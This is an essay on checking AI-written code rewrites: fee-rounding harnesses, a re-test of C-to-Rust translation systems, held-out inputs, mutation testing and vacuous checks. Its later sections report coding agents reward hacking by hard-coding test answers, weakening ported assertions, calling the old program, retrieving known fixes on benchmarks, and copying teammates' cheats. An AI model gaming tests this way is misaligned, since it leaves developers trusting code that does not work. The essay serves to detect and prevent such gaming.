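Sometimes different users need different behaviour. Wuffs, Google's library of decoders for untrusted files, has named switches for this, called quirks. If a GIF declares a frame of 6 by 6 pixels and then supplies 50 pixel values, one quirk makes the decoder use the first 36 and silently discard the other 14. The quirk is off unless the calling program turns it on. This keeps old files readable without imposing the lenient behaviour on everyone, but each independent switch doubles the number of combinations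 to test, so ten switches give 1,024.

For the fee code, the decision depends on the company's contract. If the contract requires rounding exact halves up, the rewrite is wrong and its developer must correct it. If there is no written rule, the old fee of 3 cents should stand for now, because customers have agreed to it by paying it, and the finance department can decide whether to keep it.

Suppose instead that the contract requires halves to be rounded to the even number, so the old program has been overcharging. With 10,000 evenly spread payments a day, the daily overcharge is $1.25. Few people would call this a security fault, and other systems may check their own records against the old fees. Reproducing the 3 for a few weeks and changing it separately is reasonable, provided the company's lawyers accept known overcharging for that long. If they don't, the old program should get the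 one-line repair straight away.

If the old program can't be changed and the new one has to be right from its first day, the harness needs to allow this one difference and no others. It can do this by correcting the old answer:

```python
expected = old_fee(x)
if x % 80 == 20:          # exact half that should go down
    expected = expected - 1
```

The check then compares the rewrite's fee with `expected` exactly. For 100 cents it requires a fee of 2 cents, so a rewrite that charges 3 cents again will fail. For every other amount it still requires the old fee, so a new one-cent error will show up as a mismatch. The comment should also name the contract clause and the person who approved the change.

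## Testing the comparison itself

A fee formula that is wrong on one amount in eighty matched the reference implementation on payments of $10, $20, $50 and $100. A correct formula would also have matched on all four, so the tester can't tell from these results alone whether the formula is correct. To judge how far to trust a clean result, the tester has to see whether the harness reports a mismatch for a program known to be wrong.

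Developers rarely test whether their comparison catches wrong translations. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, November 2026) surveyed 34 systems that use language models to translate C into Rust and found that only one had tried its own check on translations known to be wrong.

### Eleven translators checked again

Each of the 34 systems has a paper reporting a success rate, which is the share of translations that passed the system's own check, such as a fuzzer, a set of tests or a proof tool. Hassnain retested the eleven systems whose original C and translated Rust had been released in a form that still ran.

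The re-test ran both versions on the same scripted inputs and compared return values, printed text, exit codes, written files and, for libraries, callbacks to the program using them. If a system's own check had compared an output, the re-test compared it no more strictly. A difference counted only if the C version passed the screening rule for undefined behaviour on that input.

Every system had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects in 126 translations. Of these defects, 93 were outright errors, meaning wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs, and another 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126 faulty translations, including 56 with an outright error.

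| System | Translations re-tested | Faulty | Faulty but accepted by its own check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| RustMap | 94 | 14 | 1 (no verdict on the other 13) |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 |
| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| RustAssure | 4 | 1 | No verdict recorded |
| Syzygy | 1 | 1 | No verdict recorded |
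| PtrTrans | 1 | 1 | No verdict recorded |

(ACTOR is different from ACToR, the system whose second agent looks for disagreements.) The table is a poor guide to which translator is best, because only part of some systems' work is public and the programs ranged from one-line functions to whole compression tools.

For 81 of the 86 accepted translations, the check as released never compared the two programs on an input that would have exposed the defect. In three more cases, it ran such an input but compared only part of the result.

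### How the faulty translations passed

One of VERT's functions calculates hexagonal numbers. The C version returns n(2n − 1), but the Rust version adds up 2i − 1 for every i from 1 to n, which gives n². For n = 3, the C version returns 15 and the Rust version returns 9. The two agree only at n = 0 and n = 1.

VERT had checked this function with two tools, both times against a copy of the C that it had automatically converted to Rust. One tool was bolero, a front end for fuzzing. The other was Kani, a *bounded model checker*, which treats an input as unknown and tries to prove that an assertion holds for every value the harness allows. Kani follows each loop only up to a set number of iterations. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) explains that people often restrict the inputs so that the loops fit within that limit, and that the proof then covers only the restricted range.

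VERT's harness restricted n to 0 and 1, the two values at which the faulty function is right. Worse, no execution that Kani considered reached the assertion comparing the Rust and C results, so nothing failed and Kani reported success. The harness first ran the Rust function on the fixed value 12, then chose n only for the copy of the C code. If the comparison had taken place, it would apparently have compared the Rust function's answer for 12, which is 144, with the C code's answer for 0 or 1, so even a perfect translation would have failed. Hassnain found that none of VERT's 90 recorded passes of this kind had reached the assertion.

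The fuzzing check was hardly better. The released command only replays saved inputs, and only 2 of VERT's 506 benchmarks come with any. Hassnain ran actual fuzzing for 30 seconds on each of the 36 faulty functions that take whole numbers. Bolero reported a failure for 24 of them, but only 6 of those failures were real differences on inputs for which the C code's behavior is well defined. VERT's records don't show whether its passes came from fuzzing or replaying, so its developers may have run a more thorough check than the one they released.

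SACTOR's failure was simpler. Its translation of a poker program contained an unfinished function that returned "true" for every card. The test detected the fault and printed a failure message, but SACTOR missed it because it checked only the exit code, which was 0, the conventional code for success.

RustMap translated the compression tool bzip2 to Rust. Every file the Rust version produced began with 5,000 zero bytes, and ordinary bzip2 rejects such files. RustMap's check ran each file through `bzip2recover`, which salvages damaged archives, before decompressing the result. The recovered text matched the original on RustMap's test files, so the check passed. The Rust version also changed every byte of 128 or above to 255 and crashed on a one-byte file.

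C2SaferRust's version of `head`, a utility that prints the start of a file, can lose 4,095 bytes when printing the file that its acceptance test uses. The test sends the output to `/dev/full`, a Linux device on which every write fails, so it compares only the exit status and the error message. This is a sensible test of how `head` handles a full disk, but it can't show whether `head` prints the right text.

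RustAssure's check missed a fault in the Rust version of a C library that reads comma-separated files. The library passes each field to its user by calling a function pointer, and the check had replaced such calls with empty stubs. The C version distinguishes an empty field from an empty pair of quotation marks, but the Rust version treats them alike. A stub that recorded its arguments, like the stand-in for the bank in the payment harness, could have shown the difference.

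The comparisons in two of the systems, FLOURINE and ACTOR, were sound. FLOURINE's fuzzer had rejected all six FLOURINE files that Hassnain found faulty. Hassnain's re-test on 1,129 inputs that ACTOR had recorded found defects only in translations that ACTOR had already rejected. Comparing complete outputs therefore works for the inputs that the check runs, but ACTOR still accepted 26 faulty translations because its inputs did not trigger their faults.

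### Holding some inputs back

AI translation systems usually work in a *repair loop*, in which the model receives the inputs that failed, changes the code and tries again. The loop continues until the code matches the reference on all those inputs, so the match doesn't show whether the repairs work on other inputs. To check that, the tester needs *held-out inputs*, which the loop has never run.

Suppose a loop is repairing `round(x/40)` and has seven amounts to work with: the four round ones, plus 20, 100 and 180 cents. The last three each come out a cent too low. The model sees three fees that should have been higher and changes the formula to

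`ceil(x/40)`

which always rounds up. All seven amounts now match. But the fee for 19 cents is now 1 when it should be 0, and the new formula is wrong whenever x leaves a remainder between 1 and 19 on division by 40. The repair has raised the error rate from 1 amount in 80 to 19 in 40, or 47.5%. Five random amounts that the loop had not seen would expose the fault with a probability of 1 − 0.525⁵, or 96%.

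The procedure is short:

1. Before any repairs begin, divide the inputs into a working set and a held-out set.
2. Let the loop run and see only the working set.
3. When the loop finishes, run the final version on the held-out set.
4. If something fails, the developer can show that input to the model, but it then belongs to the working set. Draw new held-out inputs before the next final run.

People tend to skip the last step. If a team reuses one held-out set for ten rounds of repairs, that set becomes a second working set.

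Of the 34 systems in Hassnain's survey, 25 run the code on inputs in their repair loops. Only six of those have any reported results on inputs the loop had not used, and two of the six have them for only part of their evaluation. For the other 19, the reported results are on inputs the code may have been repaired to pass.

Held-out inputs also have to exercise behavior that the working set doesn't. Holding back $20 and $100 while the loop works on $10 and $50 would add nothing, because none of the four amounts needs rounding. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends comparing an old system with a new one on random inputs or a sample of production traffic. Osmani also recommends libraries that generate edge cases automatically, because those cases don't share the bias of the agent that wrote the code.

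Held-out inputs can still miss faults. ACTOR evaluated its translations on hidden tests from a collection assembled for DARPA, the American defence research agency, and 26 faulty translations passed. Fourteen of these were wrong only in how they read numbers. For example, the C functions accept " 12" with a leading space, but Rust's standard parser rejects it. Hiding the tests kept the loop from fitting the code to them, but they apparently contained too few oddly formatted numbers to expose these faults.

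A score on held-out checks is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In *When Modernization Breaks Working Code*, Mahmud, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to update 100 old WordPress files to a current version of the language PHP. The models saw one file at a time and could not run anything. The researchers then applied 630 hidden checks. The best model's output passed every check for 59 files, but 83 of the original files passed every check without any changes. Each model broke between 32 and 51 working files and repaired at most ten. A tester can easily get this baseline by running the checks on the old program in the new environment before the AI changes it.

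### Planting faults on purpose

*Mutation analysis* measures what a check can catch. The tester makes a small change to a program that passes the check, runs the check again and notes whether it fails. The tester then restores the program and repeats this with another change. Each changed program is a *mutant*, and the share of mutants that the check catches is the *mutation score*.

The fee code is small enough to plant faults in by hand. The candidate is a copy of the old formula, `(25*x + 500)//1000`. Each planted fault is one of two common kinds, either a constant moved up or down by one or an arithmetic operator replaced with another. The first column of results uses only the four round amounts as inputs. The second adds an input of 20 cents, and the third also adds 979 cents.

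| Planted change | Round amounts | Plus 20 cents | Plus 979 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 becomes 24 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| 25 becomes 26 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| 500 becomes 499 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| 500 becomes 501 | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| 1000 becomes 999 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| 1000 becomes 1001 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| `*` becomes `+` | Caught | Caught | Caught |
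| `+` becomes `-` | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| `//` becomes `*` | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| **Score** | **5 of 8** | **7 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

The score is out of eight because changing 500 to 501 never alters a fee. For whole numbers of cents, 25x + 500 is always a multiple of 25, so adding one never brings it to the next multiple of 1,000. Testers call this an *equivalent mutant*, one that no input can catch. Counting it would cap the score at 8 out of 9. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) warns that this can make developers distrust an adequate set of tests. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) removes duplicates and mutants that don't compile, but counts equivalent ones because they are usually rare and no algorithm can identify them all. For a small program, it makes sense to examine each surviving mutant by hand.

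The survivors are more useful than the score because each one points to a missing input. The change from 500 to 499 makes exact halves round down, so only an exact half, such as 20 cents, catches it. The change from 1000 to 999 first affects the result at 979 cents, one cent below an amount at which the fee goes up. There it gives a fee of 25 instead of 24.

A harness can catch every planted fault and still miss a real one. If the tester adds 60 and 979 cents instead of 20 and 979, the harness again catches all eight faults. But it passes `round(x/40)`, the AI's actual mistake, because Python rounds 1.5 up to 2, as the old code does. None of the planted faults resembled a different rule for rounding exact halves. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (2026) planted faults in the output of a translator for processor code until none escaped its checks, but cautions that the result "is not an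 estimate that the escape rate is zero".

The planted faults should therefore include the kinds of mistake an AI is likely to make in this job. For a translation from C to Python, those might be a different rounding rule, a different answer when dividing negative numbers, or a missing overflow. Hassnain did something similar with VERT by planting faults that made the code calculate a whole-number expression in low-precision floating point. Scoring each kind of fault separately also helps, because a single score would have hidden the October COBOL comparison's failure to catch any rounding fault.

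### The one system that tested its check

The exception among the 34 was *Heimdall* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026), which translates small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Its check uses symbolic execution to compare the compiled original with the compiled translation, so a fault in the software that interprets the instructions could make the check approve a wrong translation.

They tested that software first. For each of 43 kinds of instruction, they compared it with a separately written interpreter on 200 random inputs. They found a bug in the other interpreter, and the results eventually matched for all 43 kinds. They also ran ten programs in a real kernel, each on 200 generated network packets, and found no differences.

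The team then tested the check in two ways. First, they compared programs with themselves 359 times, and the check never reported a false difference. Next, they changed one field at a time in the compiled code and kept the 119 mutants whose behaviour had changed according to the interpreter. The check caught all 119. By the rule of three, it would miss less than about 2.5% of such faults. But the team kept only changes that the interpreter could confirm, which probably left out some faults that appear only on rare inputs.

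In a second experiment, Dasu and colleagues put the faults in the old program. They prepared 34 small C programs, 16 of which contained a deliberate bug, and ran them through the translation system. It reported 13 of the 16 bugs and raised no false alarm on the 18 correct programs. In one of the misses, the C code was supposed to send 16 bytes of public data but sent a 32-byte record that also held two private kernel addresses. The AI copied the mistake, so the check correctly found the two programs equivalent. In the other two misses, the faulty value never affected anything the check could observe.

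This experiment measures something different from the test with the 119 mutants. A fault in the new program should always produce a mismatch if the inputs reach it and it affects the output, but a fault in the old program produces one only if the AI fails to copy it. Anyone reporting a detection rate should therefore state which program had the planted faults.

### What the re-test could have missed

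Hassnain also planted faults to test the re-test itself. The re-test caught 91% of them for the translation from PtrTrans, 88% for FLOURINE's numerical functions, 53% for His2Trans, at least 42% for ACTOR and only 20% for C2SaferRust. Of the 935 surviving C2SaferRust faults that Hassnain could not show to be harmless, 619 were missed because they were in code that the re-test's inputs never executed. This happened even though the re-test ran 8,574 cases on the four utilities, compared with 47 in C2SaferRust's own check.

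The 160 defects are therefore a minimum, and a translation in which the re-test found nothing may still be wrong. Nobody has shown that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, so dividing the nine defects in C2SaferRust's utilities by 20%, which gives about 45, is not a reliable estimate of the total. An AI's misreading of a whole command-line option is a very different kind of fault from a constant that is off by one.

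The AI-assisted sorting of the defects is another weak point. In the blind check of 12 cases, the author and the assistant agreed on the cause of all nine that were defects, which is encouraging but weak evidence. If the nine had been a random sample, an assistant that was wrong about 28% of causes would still have had a 5% chance of getting all nine right (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). Such errors could change the totals by merging two defects or splitting one. They are much less likely to have added defects that don't exist, because each counted defect has an input on which the two programs differ, and Hassnain released the files so that others can run it.

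The defect counts are also weak evidence about current models. Seven of the eleven systems first appeared in 2024 or 2025, and the RustAssure translations came from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A current model would probably not write n² for a hexagonal number. But a better model would not have fixed VERT's unreachable assertion or SACTOR's exit code, because those faults were in the checks. Better translations can make a broken check harder to notice, because almost everything that passes it will be correct.

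### Making sure the comparison takes place

A check that passes without ever making its comparison is *vacuous*, a term that comes from formal verification, as *Bounded Loops* (2026) explains. The rule "every payment over $10,000 has a manager's approval" holds for a system that never handles a payment over $10,000, so a proof of the rule may show nothing about approvals. Commercial model checkers routinely look for vacuous passes. According to *Bounded Loops*, the checks people write by hand around AI agents have no equivalent.

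Ordinary harnesses can be vacuous too. This one for the fee code looks reasonable:

```python
for x in amounts:
    if not is_valid(x):
        continue
    if new_fee(x) != old_fee(x):
        fail(x)
```

If the amounts come from a text file and `is_valid` accepts only integers, it will reject every line, even "100", because the lines are strings. The loop then skips all the amounts and ends without reporting a failure. An empty input file would have the same result.

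The simplest protection is for the harness to count completed comparisons and fail if the total is lower than the tester expected. The tester should choose the expected number rather than take it from the length of the list, because an empty list would set it to zero and the check would pass.

A second protection is to make the comparison impossible to pass and check that it fails. *KaPilot* (2026), a system in which language models write specifications for Kani, does this automatically. After a successful proof, it adds a requirement that is always false and runs Kani again. The proof must now fail. If it still succeeds, Kani never had to establish the requirement, and the first success was meaningless. In the fee harness, the tester can temporarily replace the condition `new_fee(x) != old_fee(x)` with `True`. If VERT's developers had replaced their comparison with an assertion that is always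 false, Kani would still have reported success, because it never reached that point.

The same trick works for computer-checked mathematical proofs. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes replacing the statement to be proved with a meaningless one and checking whether the proof is still accepted. If it is, the assumptions probably contradict one another, since anything follows from a contradiction. The project added this check after finding a formal statement about the zeros of Fresnel integrals whose assumptions could not all be true. An AI reviewer had compared the statement with the original mathematics and judged it faithful.

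A harness can reach the comparison even if it has skipped some of the work before it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026), a study of AI-written harnesses that check warnings about C code, describes a harness in which the model had left a function that transfers data unconnected. The harness still reached the operation it was meant to examine, but the data had bypassed part of the program. The study's tool therefore also checks the steps in between, and rejects a harness that can reach a later step but not an earlier one. For the payment function, the tester might confirm that each run calculated a fee, wrote a ledger row and sent a bank request before the harness compared anything, since two empty ledgers would always match.

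### Releasing the version that passed

One of FLOURINE's C functions packs four bytes into a single number by shifting them to different positions. The Rust version shifts each byte while it is still eight bits wide, which has no effect, so it just adds the four together. For the bytes 24, 211, 56 and 46, it returns 337 instead of 775,475,992. FLOURINE's fuzzer caught this and rejected the file, but the released collection lists the file as a success.

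Hassnain traced the mistake through FLOURINE's logs. Each of the six faulty files was the first attempt in its experiment. The fuzzer had rejected that attempt, and FLOURINE accepted a later one but released the first. The same mix-up affected 20 of the 286 files, although Hassnain found defects in only six of them. C2SaferRust's log similarly records that its version of `tail` passed, but the released program prints the last three lines of a file when asked for the last three bytes. When Hassnain reran the system's own tests on the released code, two of the 27 failed, one because of this fault.

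Repair loops make such mix-ups easy, because they leave behind many versions of a file with nearly identical names. A team can prevent them by tying the result of the check to one exact build:

1. Build the candidate once, with the settings that users will get.
2. Calculate a *hash* of the finished program, a short code that changes if any byte of the program changes.
3. Run the held-out inputs on that build, and store the hash with the results, the inputs and the version of the reference.
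4. Before release, calculate the hash again and stop if it is different.

Build settings can change a program's behaviour, so a team that tests a debug build and ships a release build has not tested what its users will run. By default, a Rust debug build stops with an error when a calculation overflows, while a release build wraps the number around. When Hassnain reran 88 crashes and wrong results with the other kind of build, two disappeared, both overflow errors in FLOURINE's code.

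Storing the inputs lets other people judge the check later. The Syzygy project, whose system translated Zopfli, released neither the inputs for its million random tests nor a recorded verdict, so readers can learn the range of input sizes but little else about what the tests covered.

### A plugin that plants its own defects

Ordinary tools now include some of these precautions. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a code modernisation plugin for Claude Code, available from Anthropic's official collection. Claude first analyses the old program and turns its behaviour into testable rules, each citing the source code it came from. A person approves the plan before Claude writes the new version. The plugin then compares the two versions on identical inputs, with declared tolerances for floating-point results. Claude also adds edge cases and plants defects to see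 whether the tests catch them.

The result is one of three verdicts:

- PROVEN.
- PARTLY PROVEN, with a note of what is missing.
- NOT PROVEN, if nothing ran, a result differed or a test failed.

Giving NOT PROVEN when nothing ran is a good rule, because many harnesses treat an empty run as a success. The planted defects protect against less obvious cases like VERT's, in which the tools ran but never made the comparison. PARTLY PROVEN may be the most useful verdict, since it gives the developer a list of what to test next.

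PROVEN is too strong a word for a finite set of tests, so before relying on the verdict, a reviewer should ask how many inputs were tested and which kinds of defect Claude planted. The fee harness that caught all eight planted faults but still passed `round(x/40)` could have received the same label. Claude also writes the new code, the extra edge cases and the defects, so if it misunderstands a rule in the old program, all three may be affected.

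## Keeping the check independent of the AI that writes the code

An AI that writes both the new program and its tests, as Claude does in the modernisation plugin, can influence its own result. It can get a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. It can also spoil the comparison through an honest mistake.

### Fitting the code to the inputs in the repair loop

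The repair loop that turned `round(x/40)` into `ceil(x/40)` at least produced a general formula. An agent could instead keep the faulty formula and add the three failing amounts as special cases:

```python
def new_fee(x):
    if x in (20, 100, 180):
        return round(x/40) + 1
    return round(x/40)
```

This version also matches all seven working amounts. Five random held-out amounts would almost certainly expose `ceil`, but they would have only a 6% chance of exposing the special cases (1 − (79/80)⁵). Five random exact halves would raise that chance to 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). Anyone who read the code would notice the problem immediately.

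That may help explain a result in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025). *EvilGenie* gave agents programming problems in a setting where they could easily hard-code the answers or edit the tests, then compared ways of detecting this. A language model judge caught the clear cases well, and held-out tests added very little.

Held-out tests are more useful for finding out whether a large program works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests covered one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combined those features. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables or group rows, and a held-out test would do both in one query. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests.

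The gap was at most 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines but reached 100 points for some over 25,000 lines. Letting the agents work longer did not reliably close it. In the most blatant case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table.

Zhao and colleagues go too far in counting the whole gap as reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking". An agent that wrote `ceil(x/40)` might have drawn the wrong conclusion from seven examples. The company should reject the code in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. An agent that misunderstood the rule needs more examples of exact halves, while one that hard-codes answers will probably hard-code those too.

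### Loosening assertions while porting them

When a program moves to a new language, somebody usually has to move its characterisation tests too. Suppose the old Java test was

`assertEquals(3, fee(100));`

and the agent's Python version is

`assert fee(100) > 0`

The new test runs and looks related to the old one, but it accepts a fee of 2 cents or 2,000. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this kind of change *test-oracle tampering*, a category that includes edited expected outputs, altered snapshots and skipped tests. In a comparison harness, a wider tolerance or an extra exclusion rule can have the same effect.

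The safest approach is to avoid porting the expected values. The tester can store the inputs and the old program's outputs in a data file that both languages can read, and make the file read-only for the agent. The agent then only has to write the code that calls the new program. Before using the ported tests, the tester should run them on a dummy function that always returns 1. This function passes the weakened test above, which shows that the test is nearly worthless.

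### One misunderstanding in both the code and the harness

The old program supplies the expected values, so an agent's misunderstanding can't make them wrong. The misunderstanding can still determine which inputs the harness tests. If an agent assumes that refunds never reach the fee code, it may ignore negative amounts in the new function and also filter them out of the test inputs. The harness then never compares the two programs on a refund.

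*SpecFirst* gives two examples from attempts to rebuild gomplate, a program that fills in text templates. In one, an agent using GPT-5.5 listed all of gomplate's function groups at its fourth step, then never mentioned six of them again. The finished program lacked those six and failed 126 hidden tests. In the other, an agent using a small Qwen model read the correct definition of the function `Seq`, but wrote it down wrongly about 50 steps later. It reworked that part of the code five times and repeated the mistake each time, so 25 of the 43 tests involving `Seq` failed. If the agents had written their own tests from memory, the first would probably have left out the six groups, and the second would probably have tested for the wrong version of `Seq`.

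*SpecFirst* has one agent explore the old program and write a specification before a second agent writes any code. This raised test pass rates by 6.9% to 21.3%, depending on the model. But the check still isn't independent if the tester also takes the test cases from that specification, because any behaviour missing from it will be missing from both the code and the tests. The test inputs should come from someone who has worked directly with the old program, or from records of real use. Using a different AI model for the check is better than using the one that wrote the code, but two models can still make the same mistake.

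### Calling or copying the old program

This rewrite of the fee code matches the original on every amount:

```python
def new_fee(x):
    return old_fee(x)
```

If the new program works by calling the old one, no test input can expose this, even one hidden from the AI, because the two programs behave the same. The new program fails when the company switches the old system off. To catch the problem earlier, the tester can run the new program on a machine that has no copy of the old one and no connection to it, save the outputs, and compare them with the old program's outputs on another machine.

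Copying doesn't matter in a refactoring or a translation, because the agent is supposed to read the old source. But if the company wants an independent version for legal reasons, or wants to measure what an AI can do by itself, finding the source defeats the purpose. When an agent finds the answer to a test task instead of working it out, the US standards institute NIST calls it *solution contamination*.

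### ProgramBench: hidden tests from an executable

*ProgramBench*, the benchmark in which an agent rebuilds a program from its executable and documentation, has safeguards against most of these problems. Researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard released it in May 2026. Its 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the PHP interpreter and the video program FFmpeg. The team grades the results with 248,853 hidden tests, a median of 770 per task.

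Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about four-fifths of these tests and adapted the rest from the projects' own suites. It had access to the source code and kept adding tests for lines that no test had executed yet. On average, the tests cover 79.7% of the lines in a program, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. The team ran each test on the original executable several times and discarded any that failed at least once.

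That step removes wrong expectations but not weak ones, since a test that checks almost nothing will also pass on the original. So the team used a *linter*, a program that scans code for known bad patterns, to flag tests that checked only the exit code, accepted either of two outcomes, suppressed their own errors, or looked for a piece of text shorter than 15 characters. Claude then had to revise the flagged tests.

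To measure the linter's effect, the team ran the tests on a dummy program that did none of the work. The dummy passed an average of 18.5% of a task's tests without the linter and 3.7% with it. The team then deleted every test that the dummy still passed. This is a simple form of mutation analysis in which the dummy is the only faulty program. Anyone with a test suite can do the same with little effort, but a test that the dummy fails can easily miss a smaller fault, such as a rounding error.

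The agent can run the original program but doesn't have permission to read its file, so it can't decompile the program. The agent also may not wrap the original, and the graders enforce this by deleting any copy of it before they run the tests. The agent has no internet access.

Before blocking internet access, the team allowed it but told the agents not to look up the source code, and had nine AI judges review each run. A majority of the judges found cheating on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini. In most of the flagged runs, the agent had looked up source code. The judges disagreed among themselves on 40% to 57% of the tasks for the first three models, often because the rule was unclear. For example, they disagreed about whether reading the source of a library the program used was cheating. Blocking internet access avoided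 most of these disagreements.

None of the nine models in the original evaluation passed every test for any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. Within a week, one of the benchmark's creators announced that GPT-5.5 had produced the first complete solution (Lieret (2026), in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh*).

Scores have since risen, partly because of better software around the models. At the end of September, *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.5% of a task's tests when a separate controller planned its work, compared with 58.0% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 67.2% with the controller and 65.5% in Claude Code. These averages are not comparable with the 3%, which counts nearly finished programs. Both models now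 have successors, so the best current score is probably higher.

Claude wrote the tests used to grade several other Claude models. The original program supplied the answers, so Claude could not have made a wrong output count as right, but the inputs it chose may have matched the cases related models were likely to handle. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 similar tasks, spreads the work over five models from different attempts and removes duplicate tests. It also has agents try to exploit each task before release, and people make the final decisions.

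### How often agents exploit tests

The rate of reward hacking depends heavily on how easy the exploit is. On Senior SWE-Bench, a set of 100 programming tasks with internet access, signs of reward hacking initially appeared in under 1% of runs. A newer model, Claude Fable 5, later showed signs of knowing that it was in a benchmark in 49% of trials, compared with 16.7% for Opus 4.8 and 2% for GPT-5.5. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that models showing this awareness also tended to look for an existing solution. The benchmark's team restricted internet access to a short list of sites and removed from the main ranking 12 tasks on which an agent had successfully exploited the set-up.

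Much higher figures come from SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are based on past changes to real software. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, audited 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. According to gmagazine, the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful runs. Its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when Cursor closed off the project history and restricted internet access. The retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of the original score (63% of 87.1), but the score fell by only 14 points, so the agent could probably have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix.

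Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave programming problems to 20,111 agents in 17 experiments. Each problem included a faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could submit honest code anyway, report the test, or break its instructions by writing code that passed the test. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' submissions.

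| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record, and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after review by an AI that rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The statement about acceptance caused most of the difference between the first two rows. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the statement. The last row matters most for a company that relies on AI reviewers. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing it.

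Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. With one cheater on the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning and to 2 after two. But once the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

These rates should not be applied directly to a migration. Many of the experiments used one inexpensive model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. None of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem in Vaid's large networks. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up.

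The faulty test is still realistic. A migration can easily contain a comparison that no correct program can pass, such as one that requires matching the old program's random output or the result of undefined behaviour. Published benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An agent told to make every check pass has no honest way to finish if one of the checks is impossible. It needs a way to report that check to a person who will read the report.

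### Who writes, edits and reviews what

The evidence supports a fairly strict division of work between the coding agent and whoever checks its code.

| Item | Who writes it | Who may change it | What the coding agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| New program | The coding agent | The coding agent | Everything |
| Harness, tolerances and exclusions | A tester, or a separate agent under the tester's supervision | The tester, after a second person approves | The rules, read-only |
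| Working inputs | The tester and the coding agent | Either may add inputs; only the tester may remove them | Everything |
| Held-out inputs | The tester, from real records and fresh generation | The tester | Nothing, until the tester releases a failure |
| Final run | The tester, on a machine the agent can't reach | Nobody | The result |

File permissions and separate accounts should enforce this division, because the early ProgramBench runs and Vaid's experiments both show that written instructions alone are not enough. The coding agent can suggest changes to the harness, since it may well be the first to notice a fault there, but somebody else has to make them.

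A reviewer can't read everything a team of agents produces, so it makes sense to focus on places where a small edit can change whether the check passes. These include every change to a tolerance, a filter or an expected value, and every mismatch somebody has dismissed. In the new program, the reviewer should search for branches that depend on particular values, like the 20, 100 and 180 in the fee code, and for calls to the old system.

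The reviewer should also check how the agent reached a passing result. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work at a command line, now requires a full record of every passing run and gives a score of zero if the agent exploited a loophole. An AI judge can sort the records first, since EvilGenie's judge was good at obvious cases. The disagreements over ProgramBench suggest writing down in advance what the agent may consult and having a person decide borderline cases.

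For a team of agents, Vaid's results support removing rejected cheats from any shared record and starting the next task with a fresh agent. When the same conversation continued to a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. The figure was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

### What hidden inputs cost

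The agent can't learn from hidden inputs. If the tester holds back all the exact halves, such as 2.5, the agent may never discover that the two programs round differently, and the final run will fail on a difference the agent could easily have fixed.

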